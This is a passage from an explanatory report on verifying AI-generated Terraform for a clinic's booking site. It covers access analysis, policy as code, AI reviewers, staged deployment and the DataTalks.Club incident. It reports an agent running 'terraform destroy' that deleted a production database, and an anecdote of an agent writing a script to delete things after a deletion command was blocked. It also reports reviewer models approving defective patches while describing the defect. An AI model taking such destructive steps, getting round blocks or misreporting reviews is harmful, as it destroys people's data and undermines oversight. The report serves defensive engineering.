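Mathematical checks usually require someone to write a precise specification. In the original form of Zelkova, a user could check a policy by writing a second one as an upper limit and asking whether the first stayed within it, but the manager can't write either policy.

IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool built on Zelkova, avoids this by reversing the order. (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management, AWS's permissions system.) The user chooses a zone of trust, which for the clinic would be its own AWS account. The tool treats everyone inside the zone as trusted and produces a finding for each resource whose policy gives access to someone outside the zone, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*. These external findings are free. To describe the access, the tool runs a series of increasingly specific queries through Zelkova, as AWS's *Understand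 how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains.

For fault C, the tool would show the manager that anyone can list and read the files in `docs`. He then has to decide whether outsiders should have that access. They shouldn't have it for the letters, but the home-page photographs are meant to be public, so he can archive the finding for that bucket.

The tool analyses resources that already exist, so he should run it in the test account first. Its findings can take up to 30 minutes to reflect a changed policy, and up to six hours if someone blocks public access for the whole account. A finding may therefore remain for a while after a successful repair, and an empty list straight after deployment is very little evidence that nothing is exposed. AWS warns that each analyzer covers external access in only one of its geographical regions, so a bucket in another region needs its own analyzer.

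### What the formal check does not cover

Access Analyzer's search for outside access would catch only one of the clinic's five faults, the public bucket.

IAM Access Analyzer would miss the open database (fault A) because it examines permission policies, and that fault lies in a network address and a firewall. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access*, the tool identifies public access to snapshots, which are saved copies of the database, but not public access configured on the database itself. A manager told that AWS had "mathematically checked" his account could easily miss this distinction.

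The analysis misses fault B because the web servers belong to the clinic's own account and therefore count as trusted. A paid version also covers internal access. If the manager selected the payroll archive, that version would list the web servers among those with access, and he could answer "Should the booking site have access to payroll?" as easily as the question about strangers. But he would have to think of selecting the archive. Neither version would catch faults D and E, which don't involve access.

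The proof also depends on how accurately Zelkova models AWS. If the translation into logic left out a feature that affects access, the solver could correctly prove something about the formula that wasn't true of the service. AWS has good reason to keep the model accurate, but the manager has to trust that it does. Some of the simplifications are public. The tool considers only certain kinds of condition, and it reports a finding if it can't fully determine whether outsiders have access. Zelkova itself returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or encounters something it can't handle. These choices accept some false alarms to avoid missing exposures.

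According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024), Zelkova's check for public access counts a policy as public if, among other conditions, it admits more than a certain number of internet addresses. A policy that admits fewer addresses could pass even if none of them belongs to the clinic.

The most important gap for the clinic is probably the website. When a patient downloads a letter, the web server fetches it from the bucket and passes it on. If a mistake in the site's code sends one patient another patient's letter, the request to the bucket still comes from a trusted server, so Access Analyzer reports nothing. Only the test with two invented patients would reveal the mistake.

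### Policies written as code

Policy as code means writing an organisation's rules as small programs that check every proposed change and block any that breaks a rule. Khan and colleagues give the example of a rule that no storage bucket may be publicly readable, and name Open Policy Agent and HashiCorp's Sentinel as tools for enforcing such rules. The clinic can write its own rules this way, rather than relying only on the general ones that come with a scanner.

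The rules can work on the plan as well as on the files. Spacelift's *terraform plan*, for example, describes a service that exports each plan in a form that programs can read and then applies the customer's policies to it. A rule against deleting the clinic's database might look like this in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent:

```rego
package clinic

deny contains msg if {
  some item in input.resource_changes
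  item.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in item.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [item.address])
}
```

The program checks the changes in the plan and rejects any that would delete a database. This includes replacements, because Terraform records a replacement as a deletion and a creation. The program would have blocked the change that turned on encryption, even if the manager had missed the line in the plan.

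The manager could state this rule in a sentence, but someone who knows Rego and the structure of Terraform's plans has to write it. Some of AWS's custom policy checks also need someone to supply a reference policy or a list of forbidden actions or resources, according to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*. The existing policy can serve as the reference, and the check then shows whether an edited version grants any new access. This would help when the model makes a small change to permissions that are already sound, but with fault B the existing policy is so broad that almost any edit within S3 would pass. A separate check for public access needs only the policy and the type of resource it applies to, according to AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess*, so nobody has to write a rule.

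If the model writes the rule, a mistake in it may not produce an error. For example, if the rule named `aws_database` instead of `aws_db_instance`, the program would run on every plan, match nothing and approve them all. The manager can test the rule by adding `storage_encrypted = true` to a copy of the configuration and producing a plan against the test account's existing database. If the rule doesn't block that plan, it won't protect the real database either.

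## A second AI model as reviewer

The clinic manager could also give the whole configuration to a second language model and ask what is wrong with it. This takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of Terraform. Unlike with a scanner, he can explain in plain English that `docs` holds patients' letters. But the model can miss faults or invent them, and its answer will sound just as confident when it does.

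### Ways to arrange the review

The easiest option is to ask the model that wrote the configuration to review it in the same chat. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) gives the example of a novice in a hurry who asked ChatGPT for a server set-up script. The request included an administrator account with its password written in the file, and a service open to connections from anywhere. ChatGPT gave no warning when it wrote the script or when the user asked it to explain the code. When the user asked directly about security, it still missed two problems, including the administrator account.

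The manager has other options:

| Arrangement | What it adds | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new chat | A reading without the earlier conversation | Different training from the writer's |
| Another company's model | Different training | Knowledge of the clinic |
| Either model, with a scanner's findings | Rules that the scanner applies every time | Faults that no rule covers |
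| Either model, with a written list of needs (a rubric) | The owner's intent | Needs that nobody wrote down |

In any of these arrangements, the model can reply with a verdict or with claimed faults. The manager can only accept or reject a verdict such as "this configuration is secure". If the model points to a fault and gives evidence, he can check the evidence. As Leike argued, this is often easier than finding the fault.

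### Security smells in complete scripts

Firouzi and colleagues also measured how many security smells models find in infrastructure files. Security smells are patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password in the text or an unverified download. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now well behind the current generation, reviewed 430 real scripts for Ansible and Puppet, two tools for setting up servers. Two people had labelled the scripts by hand, finding smells in 341 and none in the other 89.

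The general prompt asked the model to analyse the code as a security expert. GPT-4o found 42 per cent of the smells and Gemini found 51 per cent. Both did much better on short snippets from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, at 80 and 71 per cent respectively, but the clinic's configuration is more like the complete scripts.

The guided prompt had the model identify the tool, list the smells to expect, and then check the code and its comments for each one. For every smell it found, the model had to report the line, the severity and a safer alternative.

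The researchers compared the prompts using F1, a score that combines two measures:

precision = correct reports ÷ all reports

recall = correct reports ÷ all flaws present

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a file has 16 flaws and a model reports ten, eight of which are real. Its precision is 80 per cent, its recall is 50 per cent, and its F1 is about 62 per cent. A model can't get a high F1 by reporting everything or by reporting only one obvious flaw.

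With the guided prompt, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 58 to 89 per cent and Gemini's from 66 to 74 per cent. For comparison, the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored between 42 and 59 per cent on different scripts in *GenSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025).

However, F1 weights a careless comment and an open database equally. Judging from the published counts and recall rates, about nine tenths of the extra smells GPT-4o found were passwords and other secrets or suspicious comments, such as "TODO: fix this later". The guided prompt included an instruction to check the comments.

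The smell most like fault B, the web servers' excessive permissions, is "admin by default", which occurred in only five of the Ansible scripts. Both models found it less often with the guided prompt than with the general one. GPT-4o went from two of the five to one, and Gemini from all five to one. With the guided prompt, only about one in fifteen of GPT-4o's reports of this smell was correct. Five scripts are too few for a reliable rate, but they show how a large rise in the average can hide a decline on a dangerous flaw.

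### A comparison on Terraform

Bari (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection*, tested newer models on Terraform for AWS. The study is a master's thesis from the University of Turku, so it has had less scrutiny than a journal article. The test files contained 86 known misconfigurations. The best of the three scanners, Tfsec, found 79 of them, and 49 per cent of its warnings were correct.

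| Model | Found without examples, of 86 | Found with examples, of 86 | Precision with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 | 82 | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 74 | 31% |
| o4-mini | 65 | 53 | 42% |
| Devstral 2 | 47 | 58 | 34% |

The examples were labelled pieces of similar Terraform that a program retrieved from a database and added to the prompt. The manager has no such database, so the column without examples is closer to his situation. Without examples, Sonnet found one fewer misconfiguration than Tfsec, and GPT-5.1 found only about half of the total. Bari concludes that Sonnet outperformed Tfsec, but it did so only with examples, and by three misconfigurations.

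Bari labelled the files by running Tfsec and having people check the results, and acknowledges that this may favour Tfsec. This method may also make the models' precision look too low, since a real flaw that a model reports could count as a false alarm if Tfsec has no rule for it.

The results by category are more useful to the manager than the totals. Sonnet and Tfsec did equally well at finding firewalls open to the internet (as in fault A). Tfsec found more cases of public storage (as in fault C) and excessive permissions (as in fault B). Sonnet found more passwords in files and more settings that belonged in a test system rather than a live one. The models also found a problem that all three scanners had missed, a network labelled "test" that gave its machines public addresses. The manager therefore has reason to add a model but little reason to drop the scanner.

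### A reviewer that always finds five problems

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) imitated a non-expert who asks one AI to check another's work. They had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each write three Python scripts for office tasks, such as sending a batch of emails. They then asked Claude Code to review each script for common vulnerabilities, list no more than five, and explain each vulnerability.

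Claude Code reported 45 vulnerabilities in the nine scripts, exactly five per script. After it merged duplicates, 17 kinds remained. Kahn and Hastings conclude that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities, but no person confirmed the findings. Some would be serious if correct, such as a script that would fetch any address it received, including private ones inside a company. Others were minor, such as code that never ran.

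The total of 45 reflects the limit in the prompt more than the quality of the scripts. The study didn't include a script known to be sound, so we can't tell whether Claude Code would ever have reported fewer than five problems. The study also found that the three writers made very similar mistakes, with nine of the 17 kinds appearing in the work of all three. That may be true, but Claude Code reviewed every script, so the similarity could partly reflect what it tends to look for.

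A manager who makes the same request will probably get five plausible problems whether his configuration is terrible or fairly good. He needs a way to tell which are real.

### Can an AI judge a design?

Shaw also compared an AI judge, a language model that scores material against set criteria, with the three cloud-security practitioners who rated the benchmark's tasks. The judge's scores agreed well with theirs on some criteria and hardly at all on others:

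| Criterion | Judge against the practitioners' consensus (kappa) | Practitioners with each other (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task contain invented details? | 0.640 | 0.266 |
| Is the architecture coherent? | 0.177 | 0.210 |

The two columns use different versions of kappa, so small differences between them mean little. Shaw concludes that AI judges are usable for checking facts but not for assessing architecture.

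There is little evidence for either half of this conclusion. The judge matched the practitioners exactly on 94.4 per cent of tasks for invented details and 27.8 per cent for coherence. These percentages would fit a sample of 18 tasks. If so, the judge disagreed with the practitioners about invented details only once, and one more disagreement would have lowered the kappa considerably.

The practitioners hardly agreed with each other about coherence, so no judge, human or AI, could have closely matched them all. The low kappa therefore doesn't show that the judge was wrong. The judge also scored the same short task descriptions as the practitioners, so the comparison doesn't measure how well either would find a fault like E.

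It suggests that "Is this a good design?" is as poor a question to ask a model as it is to ask an engineer. "If AWS replaces a web server, what happens to the bookings?" is a better question because it has a correct answer that the manager can test.

### Mistakes that two models share

A second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first one misses. The share of flaws that both miss is:

missed by both = share that A misses × share of those that B also misses

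Suppose two models each miss 30 of 100 flaws. If the second is no more likely to miss the flaws the first missed than any others, both will miss about nine. If they miss the same 30, the second review makes the user more confident without catching any more flaws.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains why AI systems may share mistakes. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, and different models may have similar training data and methods. The paper is about alignment research, in which AI systems may soon help judge whether later systems are safe. It gives a hypothetical example of ten papers that all support the same conclusion and all depend on the same unproven assumption. Someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

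The same could happen at the clinic if ten reviews all assumed that `docs` holds leaflets. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training models to win human approval concentrates their errors where people are least likely to notice them. This would be a problem for a reviewer who depends on plain-English explanations, but their argument is about research, and they didn't measure the effect in configurations.

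Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much the errors found by two reviews overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed them. The overlap, meaning the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number at least one found, was 52.2 per cent for two reviews by the same model and between 37 and 46 per cent for reviews by different models.

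Two reviews by Claude in new chats found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from combining different models. The smaller Gemini model, Flash, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

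This experiment has a single author, and some of its records are weak. Song excluded one set of same-model reviews because most of the descriptions appeared word for word in the program that saved them, and couldn't verify the records of the other same-model reviews. Song checked whether a model had found an error by automatically comparing locations and keywords, a method that may have missed some correct findings.

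Song also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing the two best models may not give the manager two independent opinions.

Some mistakes that models share have nothing to do with training. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check code against itself, not against what the owner wanted. Another company's model would also lack information about what `docs` holds. The manager can correct this mistake with one sentence describing the contents, whichever model he uses.

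The manager should check every fault that any of the models reports, rather than take a vote. If one of three models reports that the bookings would disappear and the other two approve the configuration, a majority vote discards the most useful finding. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9 per cent of risky proposals, compared with 22.9 per cent when the evidence came from independent sources.

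### Reviews by newer models

Newer models still approve faulty work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches (small changes to software) that looked right but were wrong. Every model approved between 45 and 78 per cent of them. These patches were deliberately hard, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones.

Many of the approving reviews described the defect and passed the patch anyway. This result comes from an exploratory reading of the reviews, but it matters for non-experts, who might read only the verdict. The faults a model describes may be worth checking even when it approves the configuration.

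A reviewer can also damage good work. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and returned a final version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all the tests:

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
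| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. But it improved its own programs, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. Both models had the full problem statement during the review. The clinic's reviewer won't have one unless the manager writes it.

The reviewers in this experiment replaced the original program, so nobody could reject a bad correction. The manager can avoid this by asking for a list of faults and leaving the files unchanged until he has checked each fault.

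Neither experiment used infrastructure files. The figures for GPT-4o probably understate what a current model would find, but we don't know by how much because we found no published test of the newest models on Terraform or Kubernetes reviews.

### A review request for the booking site

The manager can paste this request and the Terraform files into a new chat. He should first remove any passwords and keys, because he may be sending the files to another company.

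```text
Review these Terraform files for a clinic's booking website.
Do not rewrite them.

The clinic needs the following:
1. Nobody outside the system can connect to the database.
2. The web servers can store and fetch letters in the "docs" bucket but cannot use any other bucket, such as the payroll archive.
3. Only a patient and the clinic's staff can open that patient's letters.
4. If someone deletes the database, we can restore yesterday's data.
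5. If any server fails, every booking is still there.

For each need, look for settings that break it. Include missing
settings, and settings that only cause harm in combination.

For each fault, give:
- Line: the file and the exact text. If a setting is missing, name the resource and the setting.
- Consequence: who could do what, or what we would lose, in plain English.
- Test: how to check this on a test copy with invented patients, and what happens if the fault is there and if it isn't.

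If a need is met, quote the lines that meet it. If the files don't
show whether it is met, write "cannot tell".

Then list any other faults in the same form. There may be none.
Do not give an overall verdict.
```

A good answer about fault E would look like this:

| Part | Answer |
|---|---|
| Line | `BOOKINGS_FILE=/var/lib/clinic/bookings.db` in the launch template, together with the group that replaces failed servers |
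| Consequence | When a server fails, its replacement starts without the clinic's appointments |
| Test | Make a booking, terminate every web server and wait for a replacement. With the fault, the booking is gone; without it, the booking is still there |

The manager can use each part without knowing Terraform. He can search the files for the quoted text and ask the model to correct or drop the claim if the text isn't there. He can judge the consequence using what he knows about the clinic, for example to dismiss an objection to the home-page photographs being public. He may need to pay someone to run the test, but he can judge the result himself.

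Suppose he has already repaired fault B, and the model objects to this line in the new permissions:

```hcl
Resource = "${aws_s3_bucket.docs.arn}/*"
```

The claim is that the asterisk lets the web servers delete the payroll archive. The line is in the file and the consequence would be serious, so he can't dismiss the claim just by reading the file. He can check it with the earlier test for fault B. If AWS blocks the deletion of the dummy file, he has good evidence that the claim is wrong.

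If he had asked "Is it secure?", he would have received a verdict he couldn't check, based on assumptions about what the clinic needs. His list of needs matters as much as the required evidence, because the model can't explain why the payroll archive is at risk if its input doesn't mention the archive.

The request has weaknesses, and nobody has tested it with non-experts. A model can propose a bad test, so whoever runs the test should first try it on a copy that has the fault, and only in the test account. The evidence helps the manager reject false alarms, but it can't reveal a fault that the model doesn't report. The lines quoted for each need that the model marks as met offer some protection. If it lists `max_size = 3` as proof that bookings survive a server failure, the manager can ask how a maximum number of servers preserves a booking. He can also send the same request to another company's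 model, in a separate chat, and add any new faults to his list.

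## Staged verification

The clinic manager's scanner, tests and AI reviewers could all miss the same fault, which would then go live. In staged verification, a configuration must pass a sequence of checks and limited deployments, and it gets more access, data or users only after passing each one. This combines checks that miss different faults and limits the harm from any fault they all miss.

Limiting harm takes less expertise than finding faults, because the reviewer doesn't have to know in advance what the fault is. For example, a copy of the database in another account is useful whether an attacker, a bad update or Terraform destroys the original.

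### Six stages for the booking site

Government agencies in the United States and Australia recommend a similar sequence to software makers. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024) describes planning, testing, use by the maker's own staff, release to a few customers, and then gradual release to the rest. Teams that deploy systems inside their own organisation can use many of the same phases in modified form. For the clinic, the stages might look like this:

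| Stage | Evidence required | Who can judge it | What sends it back | What sends it to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written intent | What the site stores, who may see it and how much the clinic could lose | The manager | A need is too vague to test | He can't find out what the site stores |
| Scan | Findings grouped by resource, and proof that the scanner reports a planted fault | The manager, once each finding has a plain consequence | A finding breaks a written need | Nobody can explain the consequence |
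| Plan | What Terraform would create, change and destroy | The manager | It includes something nobody asked for | It deletes or replaces a database or bucket |
| Test account | Results of the five tests, with invented patients | The manager, though a helper may run them | A test fails | The same test fails after two repairs |
| A few real users | A month of bookings by 20 patients, checked against the paper diary | The manager and the receptionist | A booking or page fails | Anyone sees another person's data |
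| Full use | Alerts, and a successful restore from backup every month | The manager | Someone wants to change the file | A restore fails, or costs jump without explanation |

An AI review can be done at the same stage as the scan. Terraform has to produce a second plan before the site moves to its real account, because that account may already contain other resources.

The written intent is useful at every later stage. When the scanner reports that `docs` is public (fault C), the manager can compare the finding with his note that only patients and staff may open letters, so he doesn't have to decide what he wants while looking at a list of forty findings.

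The scan should also catch faults A and D, but a deceptive fix could hide the web servers' excessive permissions (fault B) from it, and it would almost certainly miss the bookings stored on a server's own disk (fault E). The tests in the test account would expose both. After that, real users would mainly expose faults that nobody thought to test for.

Each result applies to one version of the file. If the model edits a line after the tests, the reviewer starts again from the scan, because a repair can pass one check and fail the next, as many did in TerraProbe.

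The manager should choose the expert before the launch. CISA, FBI and ACSC advise makers to write down when and how staff should escalate a problem, and to whom. For the clinic, half a page with an engineer's phone number and the conditions in the last column would be enough. If another patient's letter appears on someone's screen, the manager switches the site off before calling the engineer. He can send her one failed test and the unmet need, which should take her much less time to review than the whole file.

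### How many faults get through

Suppose that three checks each catch 70 per cent of faults. If they are independent, a fault that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next, and the share that all three miss is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent

Now suppose that all three checks are blind to the same fifth of faults. To catch 70 faults in every 100, each check has to find 70 of the 80 that it is able to see, so it misses 12.5 per cent of those. The share that all three miss is:

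0.20 + (0.80 × 0.125³) ≈ 0.202, or about 20 per cent

Each check still scores 70 per cent, so the manager can't tell from the scores alone whether three or 20 of every 100 faults remain.

A fourth check with the same blind spot would add almost nothing, however well it scored. A check that found only half of all faults, but found them equally often inside and outside the blind spot, would cut the share of faults missed from 20 per cent to 10.

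Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule. Let a be the probability that check A misses a particular fault, and b the probability that check B misses it. Both vary from fault to fault. Averaged over all faults:

share missed by both = (average of a × average of b) + covariance of a and b

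The covariance is positive if the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In the example with the blind spot, two of the checks together miss 21.25 per cent of faults. If they were independent, they would miss 9 per cent, and the covariance accounts for the other 12.25 percentage points.

When someone runs the same kind of check twice, the covariance can't be negative, so assuming independence is too optimistic unless every fault is equally hard to find. With two different checks it can be negative, because one may find easily what the other usually misses. The pair then leaves fewer faults than independent checks would. Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the theory with data from a railway signalling program. Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for the checks available to the manager, so the following pairs are informed guesses:

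| Pair of checks | What both probably miss | What might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Two scanners | Faults that no common rule describes, such as E | Terminating the servers |
| A scanner and an AI reviewer that sees only the files | That `docs` holds patients' letters | The manager's written intent |
| Two AI reviewers | Mistakes that come from similar training | A test on a running copy |
| An AI review and tests written by the same model | Its misunderstanding of the request | Tests based on the manager's own list |
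| Any two checks based on that list | A need he forgot to write down | A few real users |

*A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten scanners, using their default rules, on 241 Kubernetes manifests, each written to break exactly one of 79 security recommendations. KICS covered 54.4 per cent of the recommendations and Trivy 53.2 per cent. None of the ten detected when a manifest lacked the pod-security labels that tell Kubernetes to enforce its Pod Security Standards.

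### Limiting the harm

Separate accounts are probably the most useful limit for a non-expert. The finished site can have its own account, separate from the test account and the payroll archive.

Separate accounts help only if the credentials are separate too. A model that runs commands in the test account should have no password or key that works in the real one. The credentials that deploy the real site don't need permission to delete its backups.

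Deletion protection stops someone from deleting the database by accident, but anyone with enough permission can switch it off. The automated backups are deleted along with the database, so the clinic also needs a backup that neither Terraform nor the web servers can access.

A spending cap limits the bill if an intruder starts hundreds of servers. An email alert is weaker because charges continue until somebody reads it and acts.

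Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. In Terraform, applying the old file again can restore settings but not data, because the file contains only settings. Suppose the manager adds encryption, Terraform replaces the database, and someone restores the patients' accounts into the new one. If he then deletes the encryption line to undo the change, Terraform will plan to replace the database again. CISA, FBI and ACSC recommend that a rollback procedure include checks that it worked and safeguards against losing data. The manager should have someone rehearse the rollback in the test account, and he should read its plan as carefully as any other.

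### Harm that cannot be undone

Downtime is temporary, and the receptionist can re-enter lost bookings from the paper diary, but a rollback can't retrieve a leaked letter. A trial with 20 patients limits how many people's letters are at risk, but it doesn't make a leak any less permanent for them.

A small trial is also a poor way to discover a leak. Companies that release software gradually watch for errors and failed requests, but strangers could copy every letter in a public bucket during the trial without causing either.

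The manager should therefore finish the confidentiality tests, including the check that `docs` is private, before any real letter enters the system. He can wait until real patients use the booking page to find out whether it is confusing.

### Permissions based on logs

To narrow the servers' permissions, you have to know which ones they need, and one way to find out is to record what the servers do. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Kubernetes. The tool logs requests to Kubernetes itself, network traffic between Pods, and activity inside the containers. It then merges repeated entries so that a language model can read the logs. In the paper's tests, merging shortened them by 99.96 per cent.

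To narrow a Role, which is a Kubernetes set of permissions, the model works through a chain of prompts:

1. Summarise what the logs show the program doing.
2. Look for security risks in the program's manifest.
3. List what its Role allows.
4. Match the permissions with the recorded activity.
5. Recommend which permissions to remove.
6. Write a narrower Role.

For example, if a Role lets a program read and delete Pods but the logs show it only reading them, the new Role leaves out deletion. KubeGuard doesn't apply the change itself, so a person has to review it and decide whether to use it.

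In tests on two demonstration shops, GPT-4o removed no needed permissions from the Roles (precision 1.00) and found 91 per cent of the excess permissions (recall 0.914). When it wrote new Roles from scratch, it scored 1.00 on both measures. An existing tool, audit2rbac, also granted every permission the programs needed, but only about a fifth of those it granted were necessary.

These scores measure agreement with the logs. Sgan Cohen and colleagues derived the correct answers from recorded activity, so a permission that a program needs once a year would count as unnecessary if the program didn't use it during the recording. They ran the shops for a week with automated customers. The network and container logs stopped changing much after about four hours, and the logs of requests to Kubernetes after about 1.75 days. A clinic that sends vaccination reminders every October would need to trigger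 that job during the recording.

KubeGuard wouldn't work on the clinic's AWS permissions, but the same idea could help with fault B. Since the manager can't judge `s3:*`, he could review a list of the buckets that the web servers used during the trial. If the payroll bucket isn't on the list, he can ask why the servers have access to it.

### Why the test account can mislead

Logs and tests from a test account are reliable only to the extent that the account resembles the real one. For example, an administrator may have blocked public access for the whole test account. Fault C would then be harmless there, and a stranger's request for a letter would fail. But the same configuration file would expose every letter if the real account had no such block.

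A test copy can also be too small to reveal some flaws. If it never runs more than one web server, the reviewer won't see that a second server starts with its own empty file of bookings.

Keeping two environments alike is hard even for professionals. For *Mitigating Configuration Differences Between Development and Production Environments*, Nazário, Bonifácio and Pinto (2025) interviewed 17 IT professionals from different companies between 2021 and 2023. Six still configured environments by hand, and only five considered their company's measures sufficient. One engineer's team used the same Terraform code in every environment and changed only the parameters, which is also the best approach for the clinic.

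The accounts can differ even with the same file, so the manager should repeat the tests for faults A and C in the real account, using a dummy letter, before the first real letter goes in.

### The deleted DataTalks.Club database

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted its course platform, including the database with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his blog, alexeyondata. He is experienced enough to teach Terraform, as he mentions in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

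Grigorev was using Claude Code to put a new website on AWS. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same Terraform project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had also just changed computers. Terraform's state file, its record of what it had already built, was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to build everything again. According to Rootly, Grigorev expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. He noticed something was wrong, but he had switched off the agent's permission prompts, and the agent was already applying the plan. He stopped it after it had created some duplicates.

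Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and fetched the old Terraform folder from his other computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and he didn't notice. When the agent had trouble deleting the duplicates individually, it proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run, but the state file now described the real course platform.

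The automated backups disappeared with the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake started the chain, but on its own it only produced duplicates. There were several later points at which the stages or limits could have changed the outcome:

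| Stage or limit | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Written intent | No, because Grigorev had told the agent in plain words not to touch production |
| Scan | Only indirectly, if a rule had prompted him to turn on deletion protection earlier |
| Plan | Yes, if he had read a plan for the `destroy` command, which would have listed the course database |
| Test account | Yes, if the agent's credentials had worked only there |
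| A few real users | No, because the command acted on a platform already in full use |
| Deletion protection | Yes for the database, unless the agent had switched it off, but not for the servers |
| Backup held elsewhere | No, but he could have started restoring the data without waiting for AWS |

The plan is the earliest stage at which he would have seen the problem. He had already spotted a strange plan that evening, so he could probably have spotted another. A clinic manager might spot it too, because questioning a minus sign next to a database requires no training.

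Separate credentials would have been safer still, because they work even if nobody is paying attention. Grigorev came to the same view. He told Rootly about an agent that wrote a Python script to delete things after someone blocked it from using a deletion command. He had only read about this on Twitter, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates why forbidding one command is a poor substitute for withholding access.

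Grigorev blames himself rather than Claude. According to the alexeyondata post, he now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to S3 and made backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, a program restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

### The cost of the stages

Grigorev gave the new website its own Terraform project but kept it in the same AWS account. He told Rootly that separate accounts and a formal approval process would be excessive for one person.

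This is a reasonable decision for someone who can read a plan and whose database holds coursework. The manager can't judge the risk as well, and he is responsible for medical letters. The six stages would also cost him less than it might seem, because the test copy needs to run only during tests and he might pay an engineer for one or two afternoons. If he can't afford everything, he should start with the separate account, the independent backup and deletion protection, since these help against faults he hasn't identified.

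Approval fatigue is harder to solve. If the manager has to approve six stages every time he changes the opening hours, he will soon approve them without reading them. Human approval matters most for changes that delete data, widen access or make something public. Programs can check the rest, and they can also block a forbidden change until someone has looked at it.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, relies on automation partly for this reason. One of its systems went through more than 50 deployments in seven days, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026). Its teams decide in advance what counts as a failure, and software monitors each step and reverses the change if necessary.

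### Who builds the stages

The strongest objection is that the manager would have to build all this himself. If he asks a model to set up the test account, credentials and automatic rules, he gets more configuration that he can't read and that may contain the same kinds of faults.

Experts make such mistakes too. According to Cloudflare (2026), the change that failed in its 20 February 2026 outage was part of an effort to replace risky manual procedures with safer automated ones.

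One reply is that an expert can build the stages once for many people to use. If an engineer spends 40 hours on a template for clinics' booking sites and 100 clinics adopt it, she has spent 24 minutes per clinic. The template could lock the dangerous settings, so that the database is always private and backups are always on, and leave blanks for the clinic's name and the number of servers. The model would fill in the blanks rather than write several hundred lines of Terraform.

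The engineer should also enforce the limits outside the template. The model that wrote the clinic's configuration switched off AWS's default block on public buckets. A default protects a non-expert much better if the credentials he and the model use can't override it.

Grigorev benefited from a similar arrangement when he was a data scientist who knew little about infrastructure. A colleague pointed him to a tutorial, gave him access to a staging environment where mistakes didn't matter, and moved his work into production once it ran. Grigorev told Rootly that this took very little of the colleague's time. But the colleague still had to decide what was ready, and the clinic has nobody who can do that.

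Clinics that share a template also share its faults. If the engineer forgets to protect one table, 100 clinics have the same hole, and a criminal who finds it in one can try the other 99. Although Lovable's customers all built on one platform, Palmer's scan found missing or inadequate access rules in about a tenth of the projects. A template also can't account for a clinic's plan to put biopsy results in the bucket meant for leaflets, so somebody has to ask the clinic what it will store there.

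### Evidence that it works

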